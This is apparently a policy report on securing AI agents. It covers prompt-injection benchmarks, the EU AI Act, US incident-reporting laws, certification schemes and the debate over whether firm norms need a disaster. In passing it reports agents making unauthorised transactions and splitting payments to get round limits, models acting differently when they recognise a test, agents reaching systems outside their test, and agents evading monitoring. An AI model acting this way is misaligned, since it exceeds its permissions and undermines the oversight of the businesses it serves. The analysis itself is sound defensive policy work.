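OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra to resist injections and to test it internally. Training against an attacker is a sensible way to improve a model, but it probably makes the model better at resisting that attacker than at resisting others. Gray Swan's attacks are therefore better evidence, although OpenAI chose to publish the result.

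Developers also change their tests as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its earlier prompt-injection tests because recent models all scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. Replacing tests that have become too easy is good practice, but outsiders then lose the continuous record they need to track progress over several years.

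Some claims give only a rank, as when Anthropic announced in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Two months later, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates for attacks made directly in conversation and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Claude Fable 5.2's system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has a separate section on prompt injection. Developers clearly take the problem seriously, and comparisons within one test suggest that newer models resist attacks better. But buyers still cannot use the cards to rank models from different companies.

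None of these attack tests would catch the split payment. OpenAI tested separately for failures without an attacker, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%. Giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI made the cases deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for everyday work either. The results suggest that a simple confirmation rule can help an older model almost as much as replacing it with a newer one.

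A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a request for NIST to speed up research on it. More realistic tests would help, but they also carry a risk, since some agents under test in 2026 reached systems outside the test.

### What a standard test would need

A company choosing between two invoice assistants would want both sellers to run the same test. Much of what such a test needs already exists, but in separate pieces.

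A standard would have to define the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues specify what their attacker controls and knows, and AgentDojo lets testers vary how much the attacker knows about the user and the tools. NIST's draft taxonomy could supply common terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities. A reasonable standard might include both a stranger who knows only the company's email address and a former employee who knows how the company approves payments. Sellers would then have to disclose if they had tested against only the weaker attacker.

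The test would also need to set how many attempts an attacker gets. Current practice varies widely. CAISI used 25, OpenAI's card gives results for up to 15, Zou and colleagues went to 100, and Anthropic has gone to 200. Reporting the attack success rate at several fixed points, say 1, 10 and 100 attempts, would resolve most of these differences without requiring agreement on a single number.

Fresh attacks are harder to provide because somebody has to keep paying for them. Gray Swan plans quarterly competitions with new scenarios and models, and it gives the full data to the UK institute and to CAISI. According to NIST, CAISI will use the data to improve its own security measurements. Keeping the attacks private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the test. When the attacks change, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the testers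 rerun some older models on the new attacks. A public body could hold the attacks and publish the results, which would reduce reliance on Gray Swan, a company that also sells testing services to the developers it ranks.

Recent work has most neglected the usefulness that agents lose when they are defended against attack. AgentDojo measured this loss in 2024, and anyone can repeat the measurement with the UK institute's library, but the two competitions scored only attacks. An assistant that asked the clerk about every invoice would do very well in a competition, but it would be so little use that the company would soon switch it off.

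None of these tests sets a limit on the acceptable rate of successful attacks, although a certification scheme that relied on them would need one. The right limit depends on what the agent can do. A 1% rate might be tolerable for an assistant that adds calendar entries but too high for one that pays invoices.

Suppose the small company expects one serious attack a week and wants no more than a 1% chance of losing money to one in a year. If the attacks were independent, each would need a success rate below about 0.02%. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 15,500 attempts, all as good as the real attacks, without a single success. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the whole competition, and some succeeded. For payments, a test of the model alone is therefore unlikely to justify a strict pass mark. The assessor would have to test the whole system, including the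 rule that the payment tool pays only accounts on the supplier list.

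## Law, certification and actual use of the standards

The small company is unlikely to test its invoice assistant thoroughly without outside pressure, because good tests are expensive and most of the documents that recommend them are voluntary. That pressure could come from a law, a large customer, an insurer or a rival that advertises a certificate. All four kinds of pressure now exist for agents in some form, but most are new and cover only part of the problem.

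### What gives a voluntary document force

A law can set a general duty and leave the technical detail to a standard, as the EU's AI Act does. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove in some other way that it met the duty.

Government purchasing can have a similar effect. US federal agencies must apply NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, to their own systems. A supplier that wants to sell them a cloud-based agent generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks cloud services against controls from that catalogue. The catalogue therefore affects companies that have no direct legal duty to follow it. NIST has not yet published its overlay for agents, so agencies cannot ask for it.

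Private-sector customers can write security terms into contracts. A bank buying an invoice assistant might demand a certificate, the results of an outside attack test and prompt notice of any incident. A small company has much less bargaining power and will probably have to accept the seller's standard terms.

Insurers can charge more for a poorly secured agent or refuse to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business with such an exclusion has a reason to buy separate cover, and the new insurer can ask for evidence of security first. But insurers normally learn which safeguards matter from years of claims, and they have few claims involving agents.

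Regulators sometimes leave agents out of their guidance. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance on model risk from three US banking regulators. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, although the guidance still makes each bank responsible for governing those systems. A bank with a payment agent therefore has to control it without official guidance on what good control involves.

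### What the EU AI Act requires of a high-risk agent

The AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety in critical infrastructure.

Paying invoices is not on that list, so the strictest rules would probably not apply to the small company's assistant, even though it can empty a bank account. If the company used the same model and scaffold to rank job applicants, the system would be high-risk. This makes sense for a law concerned mainly with health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means the Act is not a general security law for agents.

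*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the European Union's rules for AI inside regulated products. Under this amendment, AI counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An agent that just makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify.

The security duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which requires the following:

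- **Risk management.** The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Testing.** The provider must test the system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically throughout its life.
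- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to override the system or bring it to a safe stop, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must reach an appropriate level of security and keep it. The instructions for use must state the level the provider tested for and what might affect it.

Article 15 also calls for measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a planted instruction seems to fit the second description. The Act also covers the split payment better than MITRE ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy, because a provider has to consider foreseeable risks even when no attacker is involved.

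The testing rule is the most interesting for agents because it requires a threshold, which none of the attack tests provides, but the provider chooses it. One seller of a recruitment agent could accept a 5% attack success rate and another 0.1%, and each could argue that its figure suited the product. The rule on instructions for use may matter more because it would entitle buyers to some account of how secure the product is. Buyers now depend on whatever developers choose to put in their system cards.

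Providers must also monitor how their systems behave after sale. The amendment kept the duty to have a monitoring system and a plan, but dropped a planned compulsory template. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission must instead issue guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. Those for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed them with six days to spare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new sequence:

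| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a transparency duty for some content-generating systems already on the market |
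| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The December 2026 changes have little to do with agent security. The duties that matter most for agents today fall on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must evaluate their models (including by attacking them), reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

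Model developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must also give the people in these four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report, published in October, more than a year after the Code, provides a legal analysis and a checklist for these roles because it found that they most needed clarification.

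These duties leave a gap. The model's developer has to test the model, but the invoice assistant's safety depends heavily on the scaffold and the payment tool, which a different company may have built. Unless the use is high-risk, that company has few security duties under the Act, though other laws still apply, such as data protection law if the assistant leaks personal information.

### The European standards

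Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into instructions an engineer can follow. The European Commission asks a recognised European body to write them, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as technical specifications that help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the matching requirements, and a regulator who disagrees has to overcome that presumption.

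In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to produce standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by national members. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to make an exception. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the enquiry can now skip the vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first published version may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

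One standard has been listed in the EU's Official Journal so far. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286, which covers quality management, on 19 October 2026. The standard deals with how a provider organises its work and doesn't explain how to stop an agent from following instructions in an email.

The standards closer to agent security, on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, are all still under development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. It covers organisational and technical measures over the life of a high-risk system, including ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on weaknesses specific to AI (CEN, *prEN 18282*,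 2026). It does not cover conventional cybersecurity, according to the entry for the same draft from DIN, the German standards institute (*prEN 18282*, 2026). A provider will need other standards for that, and they would include many of the controls that would help most with the invoice assistant, such as protected credentials and a payment tool that accepts only listed accounts.

There is no equivalent work for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them and was directing developers to the Code of Practice. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Code cannot provide the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

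The process has also drawn criticism for being hard to follow from outside. On 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more than usual because these private bodies are in effect deciding what a law means.

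The EU passed the Act, a binding law, in 2024, before any major agent incident. This is evidence against the view that firm rules need a disaster. But legislators agreed that security should be "appropriate" more easily than experts agreed on what that meant. The Omnibus cites the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities, as a reason for changing the law. Here, the lack of technical agreement delayed a rule that politicians had already adopted.

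### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents also came before the agent incidents of 2026. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| Law | Who must report | Time allowed |
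|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and explain in it how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not require them to follow any of those standards, but a developer that publishes a false account of its practices could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

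SB 53 defines reportable events narrowly. It covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here is an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

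The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 is much broader. An agent breaking into another company's computers during a test would clearly count under it, but might not count under SB 53 if nobody was hurt and the agent had deceived nobody at its developer. The agencies' reporting practices are voluntary, so the better definition has no legal force. The small company, which develops no models, would not have to report a split payment under any of these laws.

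### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants to reassure its customers can adopt a standard without waiting for a law. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep reviewing the results.

An independent certification body reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks samples of its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Anthropic all hold certificates for particular services. Each certificate has a stated scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the product they are considering.

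A pass means that the organisation runs a sound process, as far as the auditor could see. An organisation can pass without anyone having attacked its agents. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and about a year later its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious weakness to attacks through a graphical interface. The certificate and the test results are compatible, because a well-managed company may measure a weakness carefully, publish it and still be unable to remove it.

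Koch and Wellbrock (2026) reached a similar view in *Beyond Task Success* after comparing 24 research papers and official documents. They found that ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards set out what an organisation should govern, but not where software should check an approval limit, how it should block an unsafe action or what evidence it should keep. They call this the "governance-to-action closure gap".

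Koch and Wellbrock also propose a way to decide which requirements software can enforce while an agent is running. The software must be able to see the action before it happens, apply a clear rule to it and intervene in time. A fourth question is whether investigators could later reconstruct what happened. The company's $5,000 limit on single payments passes easily. A rule against splitting payments passes only if the payment tool keeps a running total for each supplier. A rule that the assistant should "act prudently" is too vague for software to enforce, so a person has to apply it. They based the scheme on reading and argument and ran no experiments, but it would help an auditor ask better questions than whether a policy exists.

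### How AIUC-1 differs

AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Its control B006 requires a company to prevent unauthorised actions by its agents, which is close to what the small company wants to know.

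| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act, high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An organisation's management of AI | A particular agent and the controls around it | A particular AI system |
| Who checks | An independent certification body | An approved auditor, with technical testers | Usually the provider itself |
| How often | Every three years, with yearly audits in between | Every year, with technical tests at least quarterly | Before sale and after any substantial change |
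| What a pass means | The management process meets the standard | The controls were in place and the agent came through the tests | The provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| Who has passed | Includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Anthropic | Includes ElevenLabs (voice agents) and UiPath (office automation) | Nobody has had to yet |

Frequent testing is an advantage because agents and their permissions change quickly. Joshi and colleagues describe how financial firms introduce an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax the confirmation rules. The agent ends up with far more authority than anyone reviewed and, in the words of one account they quote, "no one made the decision at all". A yearly audit could miss most of these gradual changes.

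Linking certification to insurance creates conflicting incentives. An insurer that pays for losses has good reason to test strictly, but a young insurer also needs customers, and strict tests can deter them. Independent auditors reduce this conflict but do not remove it, because the insurer also writes the standard. It is too soon to tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses, because few have been certified and the early applicants were probably among the better prepared.

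Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1 sets objectives without specifying how a company should meet them. They built a prototype that checks each tool request against formal rules before the action goes ahead. It can also attach duties to a permission, such as telling the head of security whenever an agent installs software. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for ordinary use. The prototype only simulated the checking of credentials, and its designers naturally favour their own approach. Still, the result suggests that concern about speed is not a good reason to leave a written control unenforced.

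### How much of this organisations actually use

People often confuse four claims about a framework. The small company's manager may have read about the OWASP Top 10. The company's website may say that the assistant is "aligned with" it. The payment tool may actually refuse accounts that aren't on the supplier list. An outside assessor may have tried and failed to get a payment past that rule. Each claim needs different evidence, and most published figures concern the first two.

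The best independent evidence about disclosure comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026. The index covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public information and correspondence with their developers. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

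Developers may test their agents and keep the results private, so these figures don't show how many products are untested. But buyers cannot rely on results they are not shown. The sample consists of well-known products, many from large companies. Developers of lesser-known agents probably disclose less, although nobody has checked.

Surveys of the companies that use agents are more numerous and less reliable. SailPoint, which sells identity security, sponsored a 2025 survey of 353 technology professionals. It reported that 82% of their organisations used agents and only 44% had policies to secure them. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people across many industries that year, and 62% said that their organisation was either expanding its use of agents (23%) or experimenting with them (39%). Much of the difference probably comes from who was asked and what counted as an agent. SailPoint's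 respondents worked on security and related subjects, so they were more likely to know of an agent somewhere in the business.

Even the 44% is hard to interpret, because it counts organisations that report having a policy, whether or not any software enforces it. SailPoint also found that 80% of organisations had seen agents take unintended actions. These could range from a badly worded email to a lost database, so the figure does not measure the rate of control incidents.

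There is better evidence that many organisations have not applied even the basic identity controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 technology and security professionals for Strata, another seller of identity software. It found that 44% of organisations used static keys to authenticate agents and 43% used a username and password. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the sample was small and Strata sells a remedy. But NIST, which does not sell identity software, separately reported the same practices.

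The largest adoption figures are for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents connect to tools. In December 2025 Anthropic, which created MCP, counted more than 10,000 active public servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its main software development kits. Automated systems download the same kits again each time they rebuild a program, so the download figure doesn't measure the number of users. The server count excludes servers that companies run privately. MCP is clearly in wide use, but this shows little about security, because authorisation is optional.

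For most of the security documents, nobody has published a reliable figure for how many organisations apply them. This includes the controls behind OWASP's agentic list and the allied agencies' hundred or more recommended practices. OWASP's hundreds of contributors show that specialists know the list, and a vendor's compliance page shows that the vendor finds the name useful for selling, but neither shows how many organisations apply the controls. A better estimate would require surveying randomly chosen organisations about which controls they apply to a specific agent, then checking some of the answers against the agent's settings.

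## Why agreement is slow and why an incident might speed it

NIST asked for evidence on agent security in January 2026, and companies, researchers and policy groups sent more than 930 comments by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* put the number of substantive comments at just over 80.

The respondents agree on what could go wrong and on many of the technical fixes. They are further apart on who should have to apply those fixes, who should check them and who should pay when an agent does harm. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, used an AI tool to sort the replies and concluded that respondents agree on the risks but not on how to fix them, which understates their agreement on technical fixes.

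### What the respondents agree on

Respondents named indirect prompt injection more consistently than any other threat. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called prompt injection "currently unsolved", and few respondents would rely on the model to refuse a planted instruction. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity asked for at least one layer of ordinary code, such as a limit on the number of payments per hour, that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces.

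The Technology Policy Institute found that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft both took this view. Least privilege, isolation and monitoring were the most recommended controls. Even Zenity reported a general preference for extending existing frameworks, though respondents differed on which to extend first and how strongly the government should push. Most respondents would therefore give the small company much the same advice about its invoice assistant.

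Agreement about threats is weaker when there is no attacker. Anthropic described an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Like the assistant that splits a payment, this agent uses only permissions it has. Anthropic told NIST that the agency's existing guidance had no category for such failures. The October definition of a control incident has since partly filled that gap. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that inconsistency is also a security threat. An agent might, for example, approve a refund on three of five identical requests and refuse it on the other two. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

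Others worry about agents that hide what they are doing. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) wrote for the Future of Life Institute that an agent able to navigate an organisation could also evade the organisation's monitoring. He pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he said agents had produced new malware and other behaviour that no designer intended. The trade association CCIA (2026) thought coverage of Moltbook overstated what the agents could do, and drew a narrower lesson about exposed keys and weak access controls. People who disagree this much about the danger will also disagree about how much to spend on safety.

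### Where they divide

Mallah wants compulsory incident reporting above a certain scale, assessors with no commercial interest in the product, and minimum security requirements in federal purchasing. Most trade associations want voluntary guidance. TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, warned against "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements". The process suited the associations' position, because NIST had said that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines, and NIST has no power to regulate AI companies.

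CCIA proposed a compromise in which the government defines the safety outcomes it wants and companies choose how to achieve them, which would avoid tying the law to one design. But a regulator can enforce an outcome only if it can measure it, and CCIA itself listed the lack of standardised testing as a barrier to adoption. Without an agreed pass mark for resistance to attack, each company would decide for itself whether it had met an outcome-based rule.

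Both camps cite aviation. TechNet and CCIA admire its shift towards rules that set a level of performance instead of prescribing a design. The Princeton researchers note that aircraft systems must also demonstrate that performance before they enter service. The researchers estimated that agents running critical infrastructure on their own would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and said in March that no agent was close to that level. A rule modelled on aviation could therefore be much stricter than the trade associations seem to have in mind.

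### Why agreement takes so long

Agreement is slow partly because insecure products often harm someone other than the people who could have made them safer. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, made this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), using disputes over cash machines as an example. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could show she was wrong, while in Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security. Similarly, the developer of the invoice assistant could add a payee check fairly cheaply, but if its contract disclaims liability, the small company bears the loss.

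Anthropic's filing says that market incentives are "broadly aligned with improved security outcomes", because large companies and regulated industries demand protection before they buy. It later says that the market for tools that connect to agents "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both can be true, because a bank can insist on safeguards while a small company takes whatever the tool's developer offers. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, likewise wrote on behalf of computing researchers that security routinely gets much lower priority than what a product can do.

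Even buyers who would pay for security usually can't tell which products have it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose a carefully built invoice assistant costs its seller $50 a month more than a careless one, and a company's manager would gladly pay $60 more for it. Every seller claims to be careful, but only half are. The manager can't tell which, so the claim is worth only $30 to him. Careful sellers lose $20 a month on each customer and start to cut corners or leave the market. Once only a quarter of sellers are careful, the claim is worth $15. A trusted test would solve the problem, but no single seller has much reason to pay for one that its rivals could use too.

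The technology also changes while people are writing the rules. Mallah warned that guidelines based on today's systems will describe "a past state of the world" by the time they take effect. For example, a detailed rule on session security written in spring 2026 would have been out of date by July, when the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions. General rules last longer but leave companies more to argue about.

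Several bodies are working on the same problems. A company gains most from a standard when its customers and suppliers use it too, so it has good reason to wait to see which one wins. Each company would also prefer the winner to resemble its own product. The Technology Policy Institute's summary lists identity proposals from several companies. One is from GoDaddy, which sells internet domains, for a naming service for agents based on those domains. Each proposal may have good technical arguments behind it, but these companies are unlikely to agree on one quickly.

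Competition law is probably a minor cause of slow agreement, although the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, blames it too. US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones only in February 2026, so companies may hesitate to work together on security. But a 2014 policy statement still tells companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break the law, and leading AI developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum and jointly sponsor attack competitions. The institute proposes adding prompt-injection patterns to the 2014 statement, which would be a simple improvement.

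Finally, some people resist early rules because they expect them to be bad. TechNet said that rigid mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. It also feared "pay to play" identity schemes, in which an agent needs an expensive certificate or a place on a private register before websites will deal with it. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups. Anthropic raised a similar concern about multi-agent systems, where developers are still trying very different designs. These respondents have a commercial interest in fewer rules, but their concern is reasonable for rules that prescribe a design. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report incidents, which is compatible with almost any design.

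### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know which changes it will need. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If the small company waits until an attacker redirects a payment, it will know which rule it needed, but by then it may have connected the assistant to its bank, its suppliers and its tax software.

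Anthropic described the early stage of this dilemma in March, when it wrote that most attackers could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents, and that its own list of new threats came from research instead of observed incidents. It called this relatively quiet period an opportunity to improve security, though a sceptic would see the same facts as a reason to wait.

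Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. For agents, this favours measures such as logs, permissions that expire and incident reports, which produce information and are easy to revise. Although his dilemma is a good argument against fixing one architecture in law in 2026, it does little to justify inaction.

### The argument that norms wait for an incident

If these obstacles are strong enough, agreement may need a shock. The argument runs as follows:

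1. Before a serious harm, the costs of a strict norm are certain and fall on companies that know they will pay. The benefits are uncertain and spread among people who don't know that they would have been victims.
2. The companies therefore have more reason to organise against the norm than anyone has to organise for it, and they can usually delay or weaken it.
3. A visible harm changes what people believe about the risk. It also changes their bargaining power, because there are now victims to speak for the norm and politicians risk blame if they do nothing.
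4. Politicians want to act quickly, so they adopt proposals that specialists have already prepared.

A single serious incident may change the debate more than years of calm, because it can change beliefs more. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that agents are dangerous, meaning that they cause a serious incident in one year out of five. Otherwise they are fairly safe and cause one in a hundred years. By Bayes' rule, one serious incident raises her estimate that agents are dangerous from 10% to about 69%, since (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) is about 0.69. A year without an incident lowers it from 10% to only about 8%.

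The fourth step comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent processes: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop policies, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three come together, often because someone attaches a proposal they already had to a current problem. The opportunity may be brief.

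On this account, an incident mostly speeds up the adoption of ideas that are ready. Several are ready for agents, including Mallah's reporting scheme and limits on permissions. A pass mark for resistance to attack isn't ready because the measurements it needs are missing, and a disaster would not supply them. Legislators might then require "appropriate" testing and postpone setting the pass mark, as the EU did.

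In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effects on policy varied, partly with how well organised the interested groups were. Legislators also discuss many problems that they never solve, so an event can put a problem on the agenda without changing policy.

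Many harms from agents would not meet Birkland's definition. If attackers stole $4,000 from each of 50,000 small companies over two years, the total would be $200 million, but most victims would see only an accounting problem of their own. An agent that shut down one city's hospitals for a day might do less financial damage but have far more political effect. The events that produce norms may therefore be a poor guide to where most of the harm is.

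### Who has made this argument about agents

People who work on AI safety often call an early incident that might prompt action a "warning shot". Among the replies to NIST, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) come closest to making the argument in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They warn that without mature security frameworks, adoption of agents may stall through excessive caution, or it "advances unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction".

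This is weaker than the claim that firm norms come only after an incident. Hayum and colleagues describe one of two bad outcomes and recommend ways to avoid both. Zenity, which sells security products and so benefits when people act early, similarly presents a choice between acting early and "reactive scrambling after something goes wrong". Anthropic thinks that conventions for safe use form through "accumulated experience rather than upfront design", but that government can spread good practice that developers would otherwise rediscover "one costly lesson at a time". That process involves many small lessons and doesn't require a single disaster. None of these respondents defends the stronger claim, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

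### Other ways to reach agreement

A near miss can also change beliefs, if people hear about it. Suppose the legislator in the earlier example learns of a near miss that is five times as likely if agents are dangerous as if they are not. Her estimate rises from 10% to 36%, and a few independent near misses would persuade her as much as one disaster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including attacks that a safeguard blocked. The Princeton researchers recommend a system like the one in American aviation, which collects anonymous reports.

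A company can usually keep a near miss to itself, so Mallah argues that voluntary reporting will always be incomplete. The evidence may also disappear, because many business customers want AI providers to store none of their data. Hayum and colleagues suggest keeping limited records of agents' behaviour, without the content of their work, for perhaps 30 days. Researchers' public demonstrations avoid the problem of secrecy, but a company can dismiss a demonstration as artificial more easily than it can dismiss a theft.

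Liability works through many small cases. Mallah considers legal clarity the most effective way to get companies to adopt security practices, and thinks existing law on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud already covers much of the harm from agents. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The case was a minor refund dispute and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it gave companies a reason to check their chatbots without a disaster. Lawsuits still require some harm, however, and they take years.

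Large buyers can act before any harm occurs. Mallah and CCIA disagree about regulation, but both want the federal government to use its purchasing power to promote secure agents. Their agreement makes purchasing one of the more promising ways to establish firm norms without a disaster. Insurers could add pressure through their prices. Buyers and insurers would still need a way to tell secure agents from insecure ones, so better tests would make both approaches work sooner.

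An incident might not produce good norms. Investigators explain the failure that happened, and politicians want to show that they have dealt with it. If an email caused an agent to send away a hospital's payroll, a new law might require filters on incoming email, which would not stop an assistant that splits payments by itself. Rules written in a hurry are also the most likely to lock in a poor design, so companies that block modest rules now may later face worse ones.

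### What would count against the claim

A fair test of the hypothesis has to define "firm" and "serious" first. Otherwise, someone could defend it against contrary evidence by calling every earlier rule too weak to be firm, and calling an event serious only if new rules followed. A firm norm might be a specific requirement that most of the relevant companies must meet, with a penalty if they don't. Seriousness should be judged by the harm, not by the political response.

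A clear example of firm norms adopted before a serious incident would disprove the strong claim that they come only after one. The EU's AI Act is only a partial counterexample, because its high-risk requirements do not yet apply and set no specific level of security. An enforceable federal purchasing standard for agents, adopted through routine work at NIST, would be a better one.

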